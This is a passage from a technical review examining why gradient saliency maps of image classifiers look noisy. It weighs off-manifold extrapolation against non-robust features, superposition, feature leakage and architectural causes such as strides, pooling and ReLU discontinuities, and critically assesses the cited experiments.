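$$\mathbb{E}[s^2] = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[s] \approx \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} .$$

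### Digits on a known manifold

Nobody knows the manifold of real images, so in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues made a dataset with a known manifold. They trained a variational autoencoder on MNIST, using codes of ten numbers. The decoder of such a model can turn random codes into plausible images, so they used it to generate new 32 × 32 digits. They labelled these with an auxiliary classifier and trained a small convolutional network on them. Because the decoder generated every digit, they all lie on the surface it defines, and the tangent space at each one can be computed exactly.

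The network classified over 99% of test images correctly. For the gradient of the predicted class's logit, the length ratio averaged 0.31, against a chance level of 0.10. In squared length, about 10% of the gradient was on the manifold and 90% off it, whereas chance would put 99% off it. (Squaring an average slightly understates the on-manifold share, because the ratio varies between images.)

These figures show that the network has learned something about the manifold. The ten tangent directions each hold about 1% of the gradient's squared length, while the other 1,014 hold about 0.09% each, so the network is roughly three times as sensitive to a step along a typical tangent direction as to an equal step along a typical off-manifold one. The off-manifold component still accounts for most of the squared length because it has about a hundred times as many directions.

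When Bordt and colleagues displayed the two components separately, the off-manifold ones were scattered spots, while the on-manifold ones had visible structure. For an image of a three, the regions that would complete an eight counted against the prediction. However, the contrast between the components would appear even if the gradient were random. Any vector in this tangent space combines ten smooth changes to a digit, so even a random one looks structured, as Bordt and colleagues acknowledge. The sensible placement of the negative regions is better evidence than the visible structure, although it comes from selected examples.

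### Photographs and medical images

For more complex images, Bordt and colleagues had to estimate the manifold. They passed existing datasets through autoencoders and trained classifiers on the reconstructions, keeping the original labels. The datasets were CIFAR-10, EMNIST's handwritten letters and digits, chest X-rays labelled for pneumonia, and retinal photographs labelled for diabetic eye disease.

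They report that the on-manifold component's average share of the gradient was above chance on every dataset, but only slightly on CIFAR-10. In the images they used for a user study, this component's length averaged 0.27 of the gradient's length. Chance is 0.22 with codes of 144 numbers and 3,072 inputs. In squared length, the component makes up about 7% of the gradient, against 5% by chance.

The chance level for the X-rays is in doubt. Bordt and colleagues give it as 0.20, but their stated sizes of 7,168 numbers per code and 57,344 pixels per image imply 0.35. A level of 0.20 would be correct if images of that size had three colour channels. The published workshop version plots the X-ray results on an axis from 0.15 to 0.40, most of which lies below 0.35. Unless the stated sizes are wrong, the X-ray results do not show that gradients do better than chance.

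In another test, Bordt and colleagues enlarged the generated digits to 256 × 256 pixels by interpolation, which preserves the manifold's structure but adds tens of thousands of off-manifold directions. The shares fell for all attribution methods. They conjecture that alignment becomes harder as the manifold's dimension shrinks relative to the number of pixels.

The plain gradient had the lowest share of the four methods compared. The others were SmoothGrad; integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a straight path from a reference image; and Input × Gradient, which multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. SmoothGrad had the highest share on EMNIST and the medical images, and Input × Gradient had the highest on CIFAR-10 and the small digits, where it reached 0.40. Ten repeats of the whole digit experiment gave the same order in all but one run, in which no method improved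 on the plain gradient.

A higher share doesn't necessarily mean a better account of the network. Input × Gradient is zero wherever a digit's background is black, and digits rarely vary there, so some of its advantage may come from the image itself. Results on the remove-and-retrain benchmark are another reason for doubt. The benchmark deletes the pixels that a method ranks highest, trains a new network and measures how much accuracy falls. On the digits, a ranking taken from the tangent space alone, without reference to any classifier, beat all four methods. Bordt and colleagues therefore treat alignment as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation.

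### Alignment rises and then falls during training

Before training, the gradient's share on the digits was at chance level. It rose quickly in the first steps, then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues also trained on random labels and concluded that a network learns some properties of the manifold independently of the labels.

The on-manifold share probably declines because later training adds off-manifold sensitivity. A less likely explanation is that the off-manifold component is a frozen leftover of the initial weights, in which case the share could fall only if the on-manifold component shrank. The argument that the off-manifold component stays frozen does not cover curved manifolds or Adam, the optimiser used here, so that component can grow. Training against Euclidean attacks avoided the decline and raised the average share to 0.68.

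### What people preferred

Bordt and colleagues asked thirty students, most with no machine learning experience, to compare pairs of pictures without telling them that the pictures were explanations. In the first task, the students judged which component of an attribution looked more structured, choosing the on-manifold component 580 times out of 600 and the off-manifold component never. The instructions illustrated "structured" with a letter A and "unstructured" with random dots. A random tangent vector also looks structured, so the result would probably have been much the same for an attribution unrelated to the network.

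In the second, more informative task, the students compared two whole attributions for the same digit. They chose the one with the larger on-manifold share 315 times and the other 143 times, although the average shares were close, at 0.38 and 0.32. If alignment were unrelated to visible structure, the choices should have split evenly. But the result doesn't show that alignment causes the structure, because smoothing the map could improve both.

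In the third task, 217 of 300 answers favoured Input × Gradient for highlighting the object in a CIFAR-10 image, and 36 favoured the plain gradient. Input × Gradient multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, so it may show the object even if the gradient carries no information about it. The workshop version of the study predicts that more aligned attributions will be more "perceptually-aligned", which is a narrower claim than the original's prediction that they would be more "structured and explanatory".

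### Accuracy does not guarantee alignment

Bordt and colleagues also proved that a classifier can have zero test error and still have gradients perpendicular to the manifold on about half the data. For example, suppose the data lie on the outline of a square centred on the origin, and the label is the sign of $x_1$, the horizontal coordinate, with a narrow gap around $x_1 = 0$. A classifier that depends only on $x_1$ makes no errors, and its gradient is horizontal everywhere. The gradient therefore lies along the manifold on the top and bottom sides, where $s = 1$, and is perpendicular to it on the left and right sides, where $s = 0$.

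The theorem constructs a similar smooth closed curve for any number of dimensions above one. The network is an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network with the maximum-margin solution, which leaves the widest possible gap between the classes. Its gradient lies in the tangent space for more than 49% of the data and is perpendicular to it for more than another 49%.

The square also shows that an off-manifold gradient can be meaningful. On the square's left side, $x_1$ determines the label, but changing a point's $x_1$ even slightly moves it off the manifold. A gradient along $x_1$ still correctly describes how the classifier separates the two sides. Haldar and colleagues described the same situation for clusters of images. A low share can therefore reflect either arbitrary extrapolation or a real difference between distant parts of the data.

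### Faces from a generator

Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, measured gradients at generated faces. They started from random codes and adjusted them step by step to make a face classifier more confident that the picture showed a chosen person. During this process, they projected the gradient of the classifier's loss onto the generator's tangent space and measured the ratio of the projection's length to the full gradient's length. The ratio expected by chance was 0.090 for a generator with codes of 100 numbers and small images, and 0.058 for one with codes of 512 numbers and images of 224 × 224 pixels. For both, the measured ratios were only slightly above chance and stayed low while the classifier's confidence rose.

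A third generator, which took the class label as an extra input, gave higher ratios than the other small-image generators for a classifier of the same design. So the measured share appears to depend on the generator and its images as well as on the classifier.

Peng and colleagues also took measurements at real photographs, using the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion. It compresses a 64 × 64 colour image, which has 12,288 inputs, into 256 numbers, so chance is 0.144. Of the two face classifiers tested, VGG16 averaged about 0.15 and FaceNet about 0.175. A random vector would usually fall between 0.13 and 0.16, so VGG16's average is typical of a vector unrelated to faces. The table below compares these averages with those of Bordt and colleagues.

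| Network and images | $k$ of $n$ | Length ratio by chance | Length ratio measured | Squared length off the manifold | The same by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, generated digits | 10 of 1,024 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 90% | 99% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 144 of 3,072 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 93% | 95% |
| VGG16, faces | 256 of 12,288 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 98% | 98% |
| FaceNet, faces | 256 of 12,288 | 0.14 | 0.175 | 97% | 98% |

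Peng and colleagues then trained the classifiers further with a penalty on misaligned gradients. FaceNet's ratio rose from 0.175 to 0.406, and its gradients increasingly resembled facial features. This is more direct evidence than a comparison between attribution methods, because the training deliberately changed the alignment and the gradients' appearance changed with it. Test accuracy fell from 96.5% to 91.8%. This could mean that the off-manifold component is useful, since a network should be able to lose a useless component without becoming less accurate. The drop may instead come from the extra training, because the penalty acted on the sum of all the logit gradients to save computation, and the softmax output doesn't depend on the sum of the logits.

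### How far to trust the tangent space

A near-chance share could mean either that the gradient is unrelated to the manifold or that the estimated tangent space is wrong. If every true tangent direction made an angle of 60° with the estimated space, even a gradient lying entirely on the manifold would score only 0.5.

Peng and colleagues defend their autoencoder by showing that its reconstructions look like the originals, but two surfaces can be close together and still slope differently. The curve $y = 0.01\sin(100x)$ stays within 0.01 of the horizontal axis, yet crosses it at 45°. A good reconstruction shows that the decoder can produce an image close to the original, but the projection depends on the directions in which the decoder's output can move from there. The measurement on generated digits doesn't have this problem, so it is the most reliable of these measurements, though it also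 uses the simplest images.

The result also depends on the code size $k$. If $k$ is too small, the decoder misses some real variation, which is then counted as off-manifold. If $k$ is too large, directions in which images never vary are counted as on-manifold, and at $k = n$ every vector can have a share of 1. For this reason, Bordt and colleagues rejected the best variational autoencoders of the time, whose codes were nearly as large as the images. Their code for CIFAR-10 has 144 numbers, which is more than local estimates of the dataset's dimension but fewer than the count from principal component analysis. A share is therefore hard to interpret without its chance level, and shares for different values of $k$ are not directly comparable.

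Autoencoders also tend to blur images. A decoder that cannot produce fur or skin texture has no tangent directions for it, so a gradient that responds to real texture counts as off-manifold. Bordt and colleagues avoided this mismatch by training on the blurred reconstructions, but their results describe classifiers of blurred images. Peng and colleagues' classifiers learned from real photographs, so some of their apparent off-manifold component may be sensitivity to real detail.

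Applying principal component analysis to an image's nearest neighbours also gives an estimate of the tangent space, without a decoder. *Ordered Diffusion Kernels* (2026) explains that the neighbourhood must contain enough points to reveal the directions but be small enough for the manifold to be nearly flat within it. *GeoEdit* (2026), which presents a method for editing images, instead makes many small random changes to an image generator's starting noise and takes the principal directions of the resulting images. The paper proves an error bound that grows with the curvature. A decoder's Jacobian requires no neighbourhood, so curvature doesn't distort it in this way.

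The chance level of $\sqrt{k/n}$ may be too low. It assumes a random vector that is equally likely to point in any direction, but tangent directions of images tend to be smooth. A gradient slightly smoother than pure noise would therefore score above chance even if it were unrelated to the particular image. Projecting the gradient from one image onto the tangent space of another would be a stricter control.

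### The inputs a network is sure about

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the whole set of inputs to which a network gives a class a probability above 0.9. To sample this set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient of the class's log probability until it passed the threshold. They measured the samples' dimension mainly with the participation ratio,

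$$D_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances along the principal components. If the samples vary equally in $m$ directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is $m$.

For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with a threshold of 0.8, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real images. A second estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, was at least 500 for the CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for the real images. For CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, the set for "a photo of a bedroom" had over 135,000 dimensions, and the set for a meaningless string of letters had about as many.

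Salvatore and colleagues argue that such large sets explain adversarial examples, because a set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image. In their simplified model, the set is an ellipsoid of dimension $m$, and each missing dimension adds $1/6$ to the expected squared distance from a random image. With 3,072 inputs, the missing dimensions contribute about 509 when $m = 20$ but only 2 when $m = 3{,}060$. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those more robust to attacks had lower-dimensional sets that lay farther from random noise. Even the most robust had ratios of about 250.

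However, the high dimension of an ordinary network's set is weak evidence about its gradient. A classifier that depends on a single on-manifold direction, so that $s = 1$ everywhere, would also have a set of nearly full dimension, because requiring high confidence restricts that one direction and leaves the other 3,071 free. The images also started as noise, and by the same formula a million images of pure noise, with no classifier involved, would have a ratio of about 3,063. The measured 3,060 therefore mostly shows that the ordinary network became confident before the noise had changed much.

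The low dimensions of robust networks are more informative, because the gradient must have steered different noise images towards similar results. One of the most robust networks produced recognisable samples for horse, dog and deer, classes with ratios between 80 and 140. A network of intermediate robustness, with ratios from about 1,400 to 3,000, produced only noise-like samples. The correlation can't show whether the lower dimension causes the robustness or whether robust training produces both. Salvatore and colleagues also compared the samples' main directions of variation with those of real images. The match was no better than chance for ordinary networks and only slightly better for the most robust ones.

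## Could the noise come from real features or from the network's construction instead?

A gradient that points off the data manifold need not be arbitrary. The specks in a saliency map may mark real patterns that people do not notice, or features that occur in other images. They may also come from the design of the network's layers, regardless of the training data. Each of these explanations leads to different predictions than off-manifold extrapolation does, and experiments have tested several of these predictions.

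### Patterns that people do not notice

If saliency maps are faithful, the specks mark pixels that help to predict the class, even though people cannot see how. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) supported this view in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, arguing that images contain patterns that predict the class well but can be reversed by a tiny perturbation. Standard training optimizes only for accuracy, so a classifier learns these patterns as readily as it learns ears and tails, and adversarial attacks exploit them.

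In their definition, a feature is any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image, scaled to have mean zero. With two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a non-robust feature is one that correlates with the label until an attacker reverses the correlation:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] > 0 \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0 ,$$

where $\delta$ ranges over the perturbations that the attacker may use.

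For example, suppose that along some unit vector $u$, the images of the two classes average 0.1 and −0.1, with a normal spread of standard deviation 0.1 in each class. The sign of $u^\top x$ then gives the right class 84% of the time. An attack of length 0.25 along $u$ lowers this to 7%. If the attack is spread evenly over the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each one by only 0.0045, slightly more than one 8-bit brightness level.

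High sensitivity to such a pattern can make a classifier more accurate. Ilyas and colleagues also analysed two normally distributed classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu$, and the gradient of that expression is $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If the directions are uncorrelated, the weight on direction $i$ is $\mu_i/\sigma_i^2$. For example, a direction with class means of ±1 and standard deviation 1 predicts the class as well as one with class means of ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.1, but their weights are 1 and 10. The second direction, along which images vary less, therefore accounts for 99% of the gradient's squared length.

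This calculation seriously challenges the extrapolation hypothesis. Even with unlimited data and no trace of the initial weights, directions in which images hardly vary would dominate the gradient. Nearly all of this gradient would probably fall outside an autoencoder's tangent space and so count as off-manifold, even though the data determine it completely.

### Learning from wrong labels

To test whether perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that looked mislabelled. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked a target class, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier assign the image to that class, and relabelled the image to match. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

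With target classes picked at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, against 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing. In a harder version, a fixed rule determined the target from the true class, so relying on the visible content would consistently give the wrong answer, yet accuracy was still 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with the fixed rule, against 96.6% after normal training.

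If perturbations lay entirely in directions in which real images never vary, the new network should have done no better than guessing on unaltered images, which would not contain any perturbations it had learned to recognise. The result therefore refutes the extreme version of the extrapolation hypothesis.

It does not show how much of a perturbation consists of useful features, as the linear case makes clear. Let the old classifier have weights $w$ and no bias, and write $\hat w = w/\lVert w\rVert$. Each relabelled image is $x^{(i)} + \varepsilon t_i \hat w$, where the new label $t_i$ is 1 or −1 at random. A new linear classifier that starts with zero weights takes a first training step in the direction

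$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i\big(x^{(i)} + \varepsilon t_i \hat w\big) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i x^{(i)} + \varepsilon \hat w .$$

Because the labels are random, the remaining sum tends to zero as the number of images grows, and the new weights point along the old ones. The off-manifold component of $\hat w$ has no effect on real images, so the new classifier makes the same predictions on them as the old one, even if most of $\hat w$ is left over from initialisation. For example, the leftover part could make up 80% of the perturbation's squared length.

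Another of their experiments tests the effect of frozen initial weights more directly. They built a training set whose images retain only the features that a robust classifier uses. Standard training on these images produced a network with appreciable resistance to attacks on ordinary test images. If frozen initial weights were the main cause of vulnerability, changing the training images should have made little difference. However, the new images may also vary in directions in which photographs do not, which would constrain the network in those directions.

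The journal *Distill* published several replies to the work. According to Ilyas and colleagues, Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not fool other networks and found that training on them does not produce a good classifier. So some adversarial examples do not rely on useful features. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that do not directly use such features.

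Goh also found that visible features account for a small part of the accuracy in the random-label version, because the perturbations change them slightly too. He noted that the definition of a non-robust feature covers the sum of a robust, useful feature and a sensitive, useless one. A linear classifier with a large leftover is such a sum, so the definition alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. Ilyas and colleagues answer that networks trained on the relabelled images would not have generalised if all the features were sums of this kind. The fixed-rule version supports their answer, since its visible features could only lower the accuracy.

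Comparing independently trained networks offers a way to estimate how much of the noise comes from each source. Features that exist in the data should recur across the networks, whereas arbitrary extrapolation should differ from run to run. Attacks computed for one network often fool others, which points to shared features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images that they had perturbed against a ResNet-50 and relabelled by the fixed rule. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from these images. But the retrained networks of Woerl and colleagues shared only about a quarter of a gradient's squared length. Real but unnoticed features may make up much of that quarter. They probably also make up some of the rest, because two networks can rely on different features of the same class.

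### Features that share neurons

Research from 2025 traces adversarial directions to the way networks store features. Here a feature is a property of the image that a layer represents by a direction in its activations. A layer with $m$ neurons has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. If it represents more features than that, some of the directions must overlap, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. Let the activations be $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its unit vector. Reading out feature $j$ gives

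$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\, v_j^\top v_i .$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It usually stays small because few features are active in any one image. But an attacker can slightly activate many features, chosen so that their interference adds up.

Interference also appears in the gradient. Suppose a linear network has five inputs, each measuring the evidence for one of five classes, and passes them through two neurons. If the five feature vectors point in evenly spaced directions, 72° apart, the logit of the first class has the gradient

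$$(1,\; 0.31,\; -0.81,\; -0.81,\; 0.31) .$$

Only the first input is evidence for this class. The gradient's other four entries are interference and make up 60% of its squared length. They look like noise in a map, but they are determined by how the network arranges the features it stores.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied networks like this one in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Attacks closely followed the predicted directions, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, as expected when the network is linear and the attack follows its gradient. Their interventions are more informative. When they gave a network as many neurons as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When they made the inputs strongly correlated, networks trained from different initial weights learned nearly the same arrangement of features,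 and 98% of attacks transferred between them, compared with 5% for uncorrelated inputs.

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers, a common type of image network. For each attack, they compared its effects on the logits of uninvolved classes with the overlaps between the feature vectors. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two neurons in the narrow layer but only 0.16 with ten. The correlation with two neurons is high partly because the changes in all ten logits then depend on just two numbers. Without a narrow layer, raising weight decay from the lowest to the highest value tested reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. This overlap therefore explains little in a CIFAR-10 network with ample dimensions. It could matter more in an ImageNet network such as ResNet18, which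 computes 1,000 logits from 512 activations. They claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) looked for interference inside a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They used sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activations as combinations of a few learned features. A multi-step attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. They suggest that adversarial perturbations look like noise because the perturbations act on many features that are unrelated except for their overlapping directions. However, an autoencoder may activate more features on any unfamiliar input. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could vary superposition directly only in toy models.

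Superposition is compatible with both the relabelling result and off-manifold extrapolation. Gorton and Lewis propose that a perturbation combines many useful features that interfere with one another, so a new network can learn from it. Stevinson and colleagues expect these perturbations to lie off the manifold in general, because real images do not activate features in such combinations. But under superposition, the extrapolation would follow from what the network has learned, and much of it should recur after retraining. In Stevinson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks with narrow layers, the pattern of overlaps between classes did recur, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 between training runs.

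### Features that belong to other images

A map may also highlight places where useful features appear in other images. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli tested this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021), using a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image has two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square crossed by diagonal lines, unrelated to the class. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

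A ResNet18 and a fully connected network both classified 99.99% of test images correctly. Blanking out the block without the digit almost never changed a prediction, yet the saliency maps highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient reflected features that would matter if the digit were in the other position, an effect they named feature leakage. To check, they trained new networks on images with the digit always at the top. These networks' gradients highlighted the digit and little of the other block.

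The check is also evidence against frozen initial weights as the source of the noise. If the crossed square is identical in every image, the pixels of the lower block never vary in the second dataset, so the initial weights should remain there and show up in the map. They may have been too small to see, though, because weight decay had shrunk them or the learned part of the gradient had grown much larger.

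Shah and colleagues proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the task. Each input has $d$ blocks, all with a little noise. One of the first $d/2$ blocks, picked at random, also contains the signal $y u$, where $y$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed unit vector. They considered an infinitely wide network with one hidden ReLU layer, for which gradient descent, if it converges, arrives at a maximum-margin classifier. They proved that, for every input, there is such a classifier whose loss gradient has the same non-zero length in each of the first $d/2$ blocks and is zero in the rest. Its saliency map therefore highlights every block that could contain the signal equally, without identifying the one that does.

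The smallest example has ten inputs, of which one of the first five is 1 or −1 and all others are 0. The label is the sign of the non-zero input. The sum of the first five inputs classifies every case correctly, and its gradient is 1 at all five positions. Another function is just as accurate:

$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\Big[\max\big(0,\, x_i - \tfrac12\big) - \max\big(0,\, -x_i - \tfrac12\big)\Big] .$$

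One function has a gradient of 1 at the non-zero input and 0 everywhere else, which is what we would want from an explanation. A ReLU network can represent both functions. When Shah and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 hidden neurons on this task, the gradients had equal weight at all five positions.

The data in this example are ten isolated points, so any slight change to an input moves it off the data. The training labels do not determine the gradient, since both functions fit them perfectly. Feature leakage is therefore a form of off-manifold extrapolation. It is not arbitrary, because the other training examples shape it, and it should recur after retraining. It is less clear whether leakage produces the specks in saliency maps of photographs. The leaked features in BlockMNIST resemble digits, and they would look like noise only if many overlapped, as might happen with thousands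 of objects in different positions.

### Do large gradients mark useful pixels?

Shah and colleagues also tested saliency maps on ordinary images. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size and made two new datasets, one with only the highest-ranked pixels and one with only the lowest-ranked, blanking out the rest. They trained a new network on each. If large gradients mark the pixels that matter, the network trained on the highest-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

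Training on only the highest-ranked pixels gave lower accuracy than training on only the lowest-ranked ones for a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet18 on a ten-class version of ImageNet, whenever the datasets kept fewer than about 40% of the pixels. For fully connected networks, the highest-ranked pixels were more useful than the lowest-ranked ones on photographs of house numbers, but the ranking was no better than a random one on Fashion-MNIST.

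These results are evidence against the view that maps are faithful, but they do not refute it. A non-robust feature can be a faint pattern across thousands of pixels, and blanking out most of those pixels may destroy it. The test also assumes that a retrained network learns the same features as the original, a limitation Shah and colleagues acknowledge.

### Gradients that jump

The network's construction can make a map noisy in several ways. One is that a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the boundaries. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron that switches on or off adds or removes one term of the gradient. Deep networks have so many boundaries that the gradient can differ greatly between two images that look the same.

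Smilkov and colleagues illustrated this with one pixel of one photograph. They moved in a straight line from the photograph to a copy with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01. The two images looked identical, and the network classified every image between them correctly. Along the way, the derivatives for the pixel's three colours fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest entry of the gradient. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues, 2026) also attributes noisy maps to the high local variation of gradients in deep networks, which Balduzzi and co-authors called the shattered gradients problem.

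A frozen leftover, by contrast, is the same for every image in a linear model, and in a ReLU network it changes only as neurons switch on and off. Comparing the gradients of nearly identical images can therefore separate a fluctuating part from a stable one. The fluctuating part cannot be the only source of unreadable maps, because Goodfellow and colleagues also obtained unreadable weights from a logistic regression on threes and sevens, and a logistic regression has the same gradient everywhere.

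### Irrelevant features that pass through

During backpropagation, a ReLU passes the gradient on if its neuron was active and blocks it otherwise. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) proposed that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features during the forward pass. These features activate neurons in every layer, and the gradient flows back through the same neurons to the features' pixels.

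They replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a patch of 10 × 10 random pixels and trained a convolutional network. Its accuracy hardly changed. The patch could not help to predict the class, but a substantial amount of each saliency map fell on it, both for the gradient and for most other attribution methods. They conclude that maps can highlight irrelevant pixels, but caution that this does not show that all of the noise is irrelevant.

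The test result fits off-manifold extrapolation at least as well. In the version with measurements, the patch was the same in every image, so its pixels never varied during training and the loss did not constrain the network's response to them. A convolutional network also applies the same filters in the corner as everywhere else, so it responds to the patch unless its later layers learn to ignore that region. Using a new random patch for each image would help distinguish extrapolation from a general failure to filter irrelevant features, because the loss would then penalise any response to the patch that disturbed the predictions. Extrapolation predicts a much smaller gradient on such a patch, whereas a general filtering failure predicts little change.

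Kim and colleagues also blanked out activations in the intermediate layers for 100 images. Removing activations at the object's position reduced the correct class's lead more than removing those in the background, so the background mattered less to the decision. However, the layers seemed about as active in the background as on the object. Kim and colleagues judged this by eye and left a count of the activations to future work.

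Their remedy, Rectified Gradient, lets the gradient pass through a neuron only if the neuron's activation times its gradient exceeds a threshold. The resulting maps have far less background noise. In one test, new networks received only the pixels that a method ranked highest, and a lower score meant a smaller loss of accuracy. Rectified Gradient scored 0.338, the saliency map 0.446 and a random ranking 0.444. The saliency map's poor score agrees with the results of Shah and colleagues. The improvement does not establish the cause of the noise, because a threshold removes small contributions wherever they come from.

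### Strides and pooling

Many convolutional networks reduce an image's resolution by moving their filters two pixels at a time, a step size called the stride. Others use max-pooling. Muzellec, Fel and co-authors attribute high-frequency patterns in gradients to these operations. A one-dimensional example shows how a stride can create one. Let a filter with weights $K_0, K_1, K_2$ produce the values

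$$y_j = K_0 x_{2j} + K_1 x_{2j+1} + K_2 x_{2j+2} ,$$

and let $R_j$ be the derivative of the network's output with respect to $y_j$. The derivatives for the pixels are then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_{2j}} = K_0 R_j + K_2 R_{j-1}, \qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_{2j+1}} = K_1 R_j .$$

Even-numbered pixels feed into two values and odd-numbered pixels into one. If all the weights and all the $R_j$ equal 1, the gradient alternates between 2 and 1 across the image, whatever the image shows.

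Max-pooling has a more irregular effect. It sends the gradient only to the largest value in each window, so three of the four gradient entries in a 2 × 2 window are zero. A little noise can change which value is largest, and the gradient then moves to the new one. Essafouri and colleagues expect such shifts because of how convolutional networks are designed. In a weather-forecasting network, they found that noise that changed the forecast by only about 1% visibly altered the gradient map.

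A pattern caused by strides should stay in place when the image shifts by one pixel. It should also appear in an untrained network and vanish in one without strides. If the noise came from off-manifold extrapolation, we would have no reason to expect any of this. But strides and pooling can explain only part of the noise, because the logistic regression on threes and sevens had neither.

### SmoothGrad and the blurred function

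SmoothGrad, the average over noisy copies that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, approximates the exact gradient of a different function. Define the blurred version of a logit $f$ as its mean over noisy inputs:

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\epsilon)\big], \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I) .$$

A ReLU network is continuous, and the boundaries between its linear pieces take up no volume, so we may exchange the derivative and the mean:

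$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+\epsilon)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x+\epsilon_i) .$$

The right-hand side is SmoothGrad with $n$ samples, and its sampling error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The identity holds only if one averages the signed gradients before taking magnitudes.

The function $f(t) = t + 0.01\sin(1000t)$ shows what blurring removes. It stays within 0.01 of a straight line of slope 1, but its derivative, $1 + 10\cos(1000t)$, ranges from −9 to 11. Blurring multiplies the oscillating term by $e^{-(1000\sigma)^2/2}$. With $\sigma = 0.005$, the term's amplitude shrinks from 10 to about 0.00004, and the derivative is almost exactly 1.

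Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest maps with noise at 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little visible improvement beyond 50 samples. In a 224 × 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, noise at 10% has a total length of about 39, so the gradients come from points far from any photograph. The clearer map describes the blurred function and may reveal little about how the network behaves on the original image.

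SmoothGrad's success would follow if the noise consists of rapid jumps, because averaging cancels them, but it would also follow from several other explanations. The noise SmoothGrad adds to the input switches neurons on and off at random, so contributions from irrelevant features may partly cancel. The added noise also moves the largest value within each pooling window, which spreads the gradient over neighbouring pixels. If the network's extrapolation changes from one point off the manifold to the next, averaging reduces that variation too. Even if the specks are real features, SmoothGrad can remove them, because a neuron that detects a fine pattern may stop responding when the added noise obscures it, and the clearer map would then be less faithful to the network.

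Blurring leaves a linear function unchanged, so it would not remove a constant component left over from initialisation or the fixed grid that a stride produces. This agrees with Woerl and colleagues' finding that smoothed maps still depend heavily on the training run.

SmoothGrad also raised the on-manifold share of the gradient in Bordt and colleagues' experiments. Fluctuations that are equally strong in all directions lie almost entirely off the manifold, so averaging them out would raise this share whatever their cause, and the result doesn't by itself favour extrapolation.

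Smilkov and colleagues also obtained clearer maps by adding noise to the training images, and combining this with SmoothGrad worked best. Training noise makes the data vary in every direction, which constrains the network where it would otherwise extrapolate. It also makes the learned function smoother, so this result fits both explanations too. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that SmoothGrad may work for another reason, such as noise affecting different textures differently.

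### Which explanations can hold together

Most of these explanations can be true at once. Off-manifold extrapolation explains why training leaves the gradient undetermined in some directions. Superposition, feature leakage, ReLUs, strides and pooling describe what the network does in those directions. They conflict with extrapolation only if the result is assumed to be random.

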